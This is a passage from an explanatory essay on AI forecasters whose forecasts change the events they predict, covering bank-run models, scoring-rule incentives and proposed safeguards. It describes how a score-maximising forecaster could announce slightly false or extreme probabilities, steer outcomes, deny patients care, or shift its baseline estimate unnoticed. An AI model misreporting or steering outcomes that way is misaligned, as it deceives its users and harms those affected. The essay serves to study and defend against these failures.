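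The gain from averaging bots' forecasts is another clue to whether bots share errors. If their errors were independent, averaging would cancel many of them out, and bigger teams would do better. In the spring, a team of the top two bots beat the best single bot, but adding more bots, up to a total of ten, helped little. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the top ten. These results are only suggestive, because weak bots could explain them as well as shared errors could.

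Similar forecasts can lead to different actions. The four World Cup agents also placed bets, and although they nearly always agreed on the winner, their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. People will also respond differently to the same forecast. A saver with uninsured deposits has more reason to act on a 10% risk of bank failure than one whose deposits are insured.

Private answers also have less effect than a public announcement, as they did in Fehr and colleagues' experiment, because nobody can be sure what others have heard. An assistant's answers would work more like a public announcement if its users knew that it gave everybody the same one. Users can infer less about what others have been told if the answer varies with how people phrase the question or what the assistant remembers about them.

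### How much weight people give AI advice

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how far people move towards an AI's opinion. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave its opinion, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, both before and after the advice.

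Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people shifted their estimates toward the advice by an average of seven percentage points. They shifted most when the advice contradicted a firm belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Half of the participants received details of the assistant's accuracy, but the pattern was the same in both groups.

These results allow a rough estimate of credibility. Among participants given the same advice, those whose first estimates were ten points higher gave final estimates only about seven points higher. If people average their own view with the AI's, this implies a weight of about 0.7 on their own view and 0.3 on the AI's. The AI's weight may be even lower, because people who corrected careless first estimates would produce a similar pattern. At a weight of 0.3, an AI forecaster that reached every depositor of the balanced bank would have an influence of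 0.3, but it would need more than 0.5 for a second forecast to be accurate.

Judging ages differs from forecasting, and people may defer more to an AI on subjects they know little about. But expertise seems to make people harder to persuade. Kovach and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and co-authors, who concluded that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight compared with their own first opinions.

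People also seem less resistant to advice that contradicts their views than a simple rule of plausibility would suggest. In the photograph experiment, the most surprising advice had the largest effect. But that advice was only a vague "more likely", and people might still dismiss a surprising forecast of 99%.

Alexander suggests several reasons why people might come to trust AI forecasts more than human ones. Many people find it absurd when a person gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, but they expect such precision from a machine because of science fiction. An AI forecaster is also a named product that everybody can consult and cite, while only a few clients can hire a famous human forecaster. The AI's reputation can grow with each correct forecast, and people may suspect it less of political bias.

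However, Alexander sees well-informed people, including people who build or invest in AI, repeat claims online that they could correct by quickly asking an AI. Politicians are hard to convince of any forecast. The exceptions are the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which take forecasts seriously and are heavily involved in AI safety. An AI forecast about AI policy might therefore have far more credibility with the people who affect the outcome than with the general public.

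### The treaty forecast

Alexander asked the two systems about one such subject, whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. Alexander describes an "uh oh" moment on seeing the forecasts, but kept supporting the effort.

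Alexander rejected the forecast because the question lay outside the range of events on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. Some evidence supports him. Specialists in AI have sometimes predicted its progress better than superforecasters have. Earlier in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by November. Still, Alexander admits that it looks bad for him to complain that other people won't trust AI forecasters and then reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his own plans.

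Belief in the forecast could have helped it come true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the treaty has a 6% chance if the campaign continues and a 1% chance if it stops. Donors currently expect 6%, and they will keep paying as long as they think the chance is at least 3%. They all read a forecast of 1% and give it a weight of c, so they now believe the chance is

6 − 5c per cent

If c is 0.3, they estimate the chance at 4.5% and carry on, so the actual chance stays at 6% and the forecast of 1% is wrong. If c is above 0.6, their estimate falls below 3% and they stop, which makes the forecast of 1% correct. With that much credibility, a forecast of either 1% or 6% would be accurate, and the forecaster's choice between them decides whether there is a campaign.

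Donors would stop only if they gave Preseen's forecast of 2.2% a weight of at least about 0.79. The chance would then fall to 1%, so the forecast would be slightly too high. Nobody could detect the error from the outcome, because the most likely result is no treaty whether the chance was 1%, 2.2% or 6%, and that result would look like a success for all three forecasts.

Some supporters might instead respond to a low forecast by working harder, which would raise the treaty's chances and make the forecast less accurate. The example also leaves out the governments that would have to sign the treaty. But a negotiator has little reason to spend years on an agreement that everyone expects to fail, and each side would want some confidence that the other was serious. A widely believed forecast could therefore matter to governments for the same reason it matters to depositors.

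### Working out how people will react

An AI forecaster could gain influence without getting better at forecasting, because influence requires only an audience that trusts the forecaster. Superhuman skill would also let it find the forecasts that stay accurate after publication.

Trial and error, as in Perdomo's method, can find forecasts that would come true, but it needs many similar cases. Cutting the error from ten percentage points to one takes about a hundred times as many. The method is feasible for loans or hospital patients, but not for a treaty that two governments will negotiate once.

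Perdomo proves that forecasts found in this way can pass every calibration test and still have an average squared error as large as any alternative would produce. For the balanced bank with an influence of 0.8, forecasts of 11%, 50% and 89% are all self-consistent, but the average squared error is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.10 at the other two. A forecaster who looked only at calibration would have no reason to move away from 50%. The records would also make it seem as though the forecasts weren't affecting the outcomes.

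Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that some learning methods converge to a self-consistent mixture of models however people react to the predictions. This holds for any method whose long-run average performance is at least as good as that of the best single model in hindsight. Finding a single self-consistent model without randomising can be computationally very hard. The convergence result suggests that developers who keep retraining an AI forecaster on recent events may arrive at self-consistent forecasts without intending to, but it doesn't determine which ones.

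For an event that happens only once, a forecaster has to work out in advance how people would react to each possible forecast, such as how many depositors would withdraw if the forecast were 11% and how many if it were 89%. This requires estimating the causal effect of announcing the forecast, not just what tends to happen when forecasts are high.

Today's AI forecasters are relatively weak on conditional questions, so matching human forecasters on standard questions doesn't imply matching them at finding self-consistent forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions and will improve gradually. They are now testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can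 reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with a real bank or election.

### A thousand consistent forecasts

AI forecasters can also answer many more questions than people can. Alexander gives the example of ten yes-or-no variables, which have 1,024 possible combinations. Nobody would ask human forecasters to estimate the chance of each, but having an AI do it would cost only somewhat more than asking it fewer questions.

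The number of self-consistent forecasts can grow just as quickly. Suppose a forecaster has an influence of 0.8 on each of ten balanced banks, and that what happens at one bank doesn't affect the others. Each bank has two stable accurate forecasts, 11% and 89%. The forecaster can choose separately for each bank, so there are

2¹⁰ = 1,024

stable joint forecasts, and all of them would come true in the sense that every announced probability would be correct. Depending on which one the forecaster announces, the expected number of failures ranges from about one to about nine. Including the unstable forecast of 50% for each bank brings the total to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

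The number of stable joint forecasts can be far smaller than 1,024 when the questions are linked. If depositors react only to the average forecast for all ten banks, every bank has the same chance of failure. The only stable joint forecasts are then 11% for every bank and 89% for every bank, and a forecast that five banks are safe and five are in danger can't be accurate. Real banks fall between these two cases, since depositors look at their own bank but also panic when others fail. The figure of 1,024 therefore applies only if the ten events are unrelated.

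A post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, conjectured that in a complex environment the set of self-consistent predictions is probably very large. Its example is an AI system that predicts events in the laboratory where it runs, and whose predictions the staff read. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, Bob tries to make peace and she supports him.

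The post originally argued that training would lead such a system to choose whichever prediction was easiest to get right, but its author later withdrew this claim. Suppose the system currently predicts a quarrel 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time, and whichever it predicts comes true. Quarrels then make up 70% of the cases in the training data, matching the system's predictions. Training improves its descriptions of both events but does not push it to predict reconciliation more often, even if reconciliations are easier to describe. The proportions may still drift, and the system may favour simpler predictions because they are easier to learn.

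The withdrawal applies to training that adjusts a model in small steps to fit the data it sees. If developers instead tried many complete models and kept the one with the best score, they could end up with one that steered people towards easily predicted outcomes. The conjecture about the number of self-consistent predictions doesn't depend on the withdrawn claim, but nobody has counted such predictions for any real environment. Most of them would also be of no use to a forecaster nobody heard or believed.

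### The factor that limits them now

Skill is no longer the main obstacle to AI forecasters' influence. On ordinary questions, they are about as good as the most trusted human forecasters, and few members of the public could tell if they became somewhat better. They are still less skilled at predicting how people will react to a forecast, which makes it harder for them to use their influence deliberately. But if an audience believed their forecasts, it would still react to them.

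For most events, reach is currently the tightest limit on an AI forecaster's influence. If 1% of the people involved hear an AI's forecast and give it a weight of 0.3, its influence is 0.003, and under the averaging formula every accurate forecast lies within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline. Complete trust would raise its influence only to 0.01, whereas reaching everybody with no change in trust would raise it to 0.3. Reach could also grow very quickly, because the systems are cheap and the audience already has access to them. A large news site or a popular assistant could start showing AI forecasts to everyone within days.

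Credibility would then become the limit. At a weight of 0.3, even an AI forecaster that everyone heard would have only one accurate forecast for the balanced bank, and people may take years to give a new source more weight than that. Credibility is probably already the limit in small groups whose members read the same things. The donors behind the treaty campaign could all have read the 1% forecast in a morning, and Alexander, who did read it, carried on because he didn't find it convincing enough.

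## What accuracy leaves undecided, and what could limit the choice

Aiming for accuracy settles what a forecaster should announce only when exactly one forecast would come true. With an influence of 0.8, the balanced bank's forecaster can announce an 11%, 50% or 89% chance of failure and be exactly right in each case. The choice would matter a great deal to depositors, but something other than accuracy has to decide it, such as the forecaster's own preferences, the figure it started from, or how someone grades it.

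### Scores favour certainty

A common way to grade probability forecasts is by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the squared gap between that number and the announced probability. If a forecast q is self-consistent, the event happens with probability q, so the average error is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.10 for the 89% and 11% forecasts and 0.25 for the 50% forecast. The 50% forecast is just as honest, but a forecaster who wants a good score would avoid it.

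Other standard scores have the same bias. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, when the forecast can't affect the event, forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others scores worse than at least one of them. So no strictly proper rule could make 50% the best choice for the balanced bank. In the startup example, 80% always scores worse than at least one of 10% and 90%.

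For the uninsured bank with a 30% baseline, the average error is 0.06 at the self-consistent forecast of 6% and 0.14 at the self-consistent forecast of 83%. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore steer that bank towards survival. For the same reason, it would steer a bank with a 70% baseline towards failure.

### Slightly false forecasts can score even better

A forecaster can often improve its score further by exaggerating. If it announces q and the actual chance becomes f, the average squared error is

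f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. Slightly exaggerating a self-consistent forecast adds almost no penalty, since an error of one percentage point adds only 0.0001. But if the exaggeration makes the event more predictable, the first term falls immediately.

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance | Average squared error |
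|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 89% | 89% | 0.100 |
| 94% | 90% | 0.094 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The best score for the balanced bank comes from announcing about 94%, or its mirror image, 6%. A false claim of certainty scores as well as the honest 89%. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero shows how large the best exaggeration is:

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − 0.5)

The forecast's error equals the slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it is zero only if the response function is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%. The formula doesn't cover cases where announcing 0% or 100% scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

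This can happen even if only one forecast is self-consistent. For the insured bank, whose response function is f(q) = 0.04 + 0.5q, the average error is 0.04 + 0.42q. The honest forecast of 8% has an average error of about 0.07. Announcing 0% is false but lowers the average error to 0.04. It also makes the bank safer, since the bank then fails 4% of the time instead of 8%.

Choosing the forecast with the best score can do harm. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can match the risk that results from it, because any figure above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other figure leaves it at 90%. The forecaster scores best by announcing exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

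The possible error depends on the forecaster's influence, λ. Under the squared-error score, the error is at most half the steepest slope of the response function, so a slope of 0.5 allows an error of up to 25 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the limit at that slope is about 11 points. Since the slope is proportional to λ, a forecaster with a λ of 0.02 would gain very little from exaggerating unless people reacted extremely sharply.

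Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random response functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them; the rest took too long to compute. The announced probabilities were an average distance of 0.100 from the actual ones (standard deviation 0.077), which is about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The error had a correlation of only 0.31 with the strength of the response, and 0.41 with how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving all five outcomes the same probability. The simulated responses were linear and so almost always had a single self-consistent forecast. The figures therefore measure misreporting, not how often a forecaster would have several self-consistent forecasts to choose from.

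For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the misreporting arbitrarily small, but only if accuracy matters enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreporting arbitrarily small.

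### Having a choice doesn't mean using it

These results describe a forecaster that chooses its announcement to get the best expected score, taking into account how the announcement will change the outcome. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such a forecaster, and the results don't show that any real forecaster steers events.

A model trained on a fixed record of past events can't improve its score by influencing those events, because they have already happened. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as improving the forecast while holding the outcome fixed. If such a model later has to forecast the balanced bank and correctly predicts how depositors will react, it can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. A forecast of 94% would be too high, because the bank would then fail only 90% of the time. Which self-consistent forecast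 the model settles on depends on where it starts and how it searches, and its training doesn't favor the more certain ones.

This argument is about what training rewards, and a trained model may still behave differently in new situations. Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise anyway:

- The model may itself search for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Developers or market competition may select models by how well they do in use.
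- What a model learned from past data may carry over badly to a world that its forecasts affect.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than small adjustments to fit data.

Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training settings could select for steering without anybody intending it.

I therefore think it is possible but unproven that today's AI forecasters steer outcomes. Most of them have too little influence for it to matter yet, and the proposed safeguards are mainly for forecasters with much more influence.

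### Fewer readers, or better-informed ones

The most direct safeguard is to reduce reach, by showing the forecast to fewer people or publishing it only after they have acted. This works however much people trust the forecaster, because they can't react to a forecast they haven't seen. At the balanced bank, a forecaster with a credibility of 0.9 has a second accurate forecast only if more than 56% of depositors see the forecast. If only half see it, 50% is the only forecast that would come true.

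Restricting who sees a forecast also limits who can use it. If the bank really is weak, the depositors who don't see the forecast miss a warning they needed. The restriction has to be very tight when a few people can decide the outcome, as at a bank already close to failing.

The forecaster could also publish the baseline beside the forecast, for example "50% if nobody had seen this forecast, 89% now that you have". Readers who would have taken the 89% as evidence about the bank's finances might then react less. If that brought influence below the threshold of 0.5, the 89% forecast would no longer come true.

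Publishing the baseline may not weaken the reaction that far. Depositors have to worry about what other depositors will do, and the relevant figure for that is still 89%, just as the random forecasts were relevant in the bank-run experiment. The baseline is more likely to help when people use a forecast to judge the facts, as the donors did when deciding whether a treaty campaign was worth funding.

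Readers lose nothing by seeing the baseline, and the 39-point gap would show them how much of the risk came from the announcement. But once the forecast is published, nobody can check the baseline against what happens, so readers would have to trust the forecaster about the baseline too.

### Forecasting as though nobody will read it

A forecaster could instead estimate how likely the event is if the forecast stays hidden. The only right answer is then the baseline, so the forecaster has nothing to choose. Hudson and Treutlein describe a way to train an AI system to do this, which they credit to Armstrong. The operators hide a small, random share of the system's forecasts until the events are over, and train it only on those. The system learns to forecast as though nobody will read its answer, even though people usually will.

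The answer can be wrong as soon as people read it. Under the averaging formula, the error is

λ × |g(p0) − p0|

so it grows in proportion to influence. It is two percentage points for the insured bank, and 60 for the road with an 80% baseline if the forecaster has full influence. Heitzig objects that the premise of the question is false for anyone who reads the answer, so the forecast describes the wrong world. It is still useful to somebody deciding whether to intervene, who needs to know what would happen otherwise.

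The training is slow and expensive, and it uses none of the outcomes that followed published forecasts. Operators may also uncover a hidden answer by asking the question again in different words, and act on the reply. The forecast then influences the outcome, and training on that outcome brings back the tendency towards self-consistent forecasts.

A second forecaster can have the same effect. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a hidden-answer system and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each system forecasts as if people will read the other's forecast but not its own. If the two systems forecast the balanced bank at an influence of 0.8 and one starts at 52%, each corrects for the other's forecast until both reach 89%, as a single forecaster would by correcting its own. They can agree only on 11%, 50% or 89%, the same forecasts available to a single system with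 nothing hidden.

Asking about a world with no AI forecasters would avoid this, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train a system to answer that question. Such a world might also be too different from ours for the answer to be very useful, especially on a subject like AI policy.

### Dividing the influence

Having several forecasters reduces the incentive to exaggerate. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market that publishes a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. A trader with a small weight can hardly move the average, so their score depends more on accuracy than on influence. If ten equally weighted traders forecast the balanced bank, the exaggeration that scores best near 89% falls from about five percentage points to about one.

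The market can still settle near either 89% or 11%, because a trader does best by joining the others at whichever of the two they are near, as with the ten forecasters who each had a tenth of the depositors. No single trader chooses the outcome, and the facts don't determine it either. Readers lose little by consulting a market instead of one forecaster, but when the traders' combined influence is high, this safeguard doesn't change the number of accurate forecasts.

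Hudson proposes making forecasters compete by scoring each one on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering towards a predictable outcome makes every forecaster more accurate, so no forecaster gains an advantage by doing it. The method is for decision-makers who want to know what would happen under each action they could take.

In the intensive care example, a forecaster scored alone does best by reporting that patients have a 90% risk without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the outcome is easy to predict. Two competing forecasters have no reason to do this. If they both report a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it, the hospital can see that the care works. In a simple simulated environment, competitive training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

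This method should work however much the hospital trusts its forecasters, and it lets the hospital choose the outcome. It needs at least two capable forecasters, and the main proof assumes they know the true probabilities. It also needs someone who can choose the action. Nobody chooses for all the depositors of a bank, so the method doesn't solve the problem of a public forecast.

### Reporting a range

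Heitzig's proposal removes the forecaster's choice of forecast without trying to limit the forecaster's influence. The forecaster reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. For a simple yes-or-no question, this set is usually an interval from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting for people's reactions.

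| Bank | Influence | Baseline | Actual chance if the baseline is published | Heitzig's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 0.625 | 4% | 6% | 4–8% |
| Uninsured | 0.8 | 30% | 18% | 6–30% |
| Uninsured | 0.8 | 49% | 48% | 11–49% |
| Uninsured | 0.8 | 51% | 52% | 51–89% |

The result requires the response function to be continuous and never fall, which rules out roads that people avoid. It also requires that announcing a range produce a chance of failure that some single figure in the range would have produced. If both conditions hold, the actual chance stays inside the interval after people have read it.

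Under the averaging formula, the interval can't be wider than the forecaster's influence, λ, because its far end is a self-consistent forecast and every such forecast lies within λ of the baseline. At an influence of 0.02, the interval is at most two percentage points wide, and readers lose almost nothing. At 0.8, it could be as much as 80 points wide, which many readers would find too vague to act on.

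The last two rows of the table show another weakness. Moving the baseline from 49% to 51% changes the answer from "11–49%" to "51–89%". A forecaster that can't choose its answer directly could still get the one it wants by shifting its estimate of the baseline by two points, and probably nobody would notice.

The interval also leaves out self-consistent forecasts that repeated correction from the baseline wouldn't reach. For the bank with a 30% baseline, it excludes a forecast of 83%, which would come true if announced. Heitzig's broader version includes every self-consistent forecast. In the startup example, where the founder also reacts badly to vague answers, the narrow version gives 10% to about 26% plus some scattered values up to 40%, while the broad one gives 10–90%. Both rules remove the forecaster's discretion, but somebody has to choose between them beforehand.

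### Written rules for what to release

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a design called Scientist AI. Its Predictor estimates probabilities, while separate software, the Scaffold, controls what to release.

Developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data, and no part of the training could reward it for the effects of its answers. It would still learn to predict those effects when asked. The Scaffold could then look for a forecast q that the Predictor would still give if q were published, so that f(q) = q. If there were several, the Scaffold would choose by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there were none, it could release the forecast that comes closest to meeting the condition.

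Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold would also compare the risk of a specified harm with and without its release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. The system therefore returns "noprediction".

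Suppose the specified harm is the balanced bank's failure. If the system releases no forecast, the odds of failure are even. Releasing the 89% forecast would raise them to about 8 to 1, so the system would withhold it. Releasing 50% would leave the odds unchanged and releasing 11% would reduce them, so the system would release 11% if its rule were to choose the least harmful forecast.

The rule still works when the forecaster has high influence, but the forecast it selects then determines what happens to the bank. Few people would object to a rule that keeps a bank open. If two forecasts would elect different candidates, though, a rule based on harm would let whoever wrote it pick the winner. Auditing the rule lets people see what it is but doesn't make it neutral. For example, "Release the forecast with the best expected score" would be easy to audit but would favour certainty. Heitzig suggests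 the interval as a rule that leaves no discretion, although the interval is a range and the Scaffold releases a single answer.

Users would lose answers to some of the questions they care about most, because a trusted forecast of a disaster is more likely to trigger the check. Silence may also be risky. If a system that normally answers questions about banks refused to answer one about a particular bank, that bank's depositors might well panic. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, and say that cases where it is risky need separate analysis.

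Small effects can also add up. If the Scaffold allowed any release that raised the odds of failure by less than 10%, twenty releases that each came close to the limit could together multiply the odds by almost seven, raising a bank's chance of failure from 50% to about 87%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers would have to check the whole series of releases as well as each one.

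The paper gives requirements and proofs for a system that developers haven't fully built yet. Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, assuming that such Predictors are rare and that training doesn't make them much more common. The authors argue for both assumptions but can't yet calculate how rare dangerous Predictors would be. They also leave interacting Predictors to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover two Predictors that forecast the same event and take each other's answers into account.
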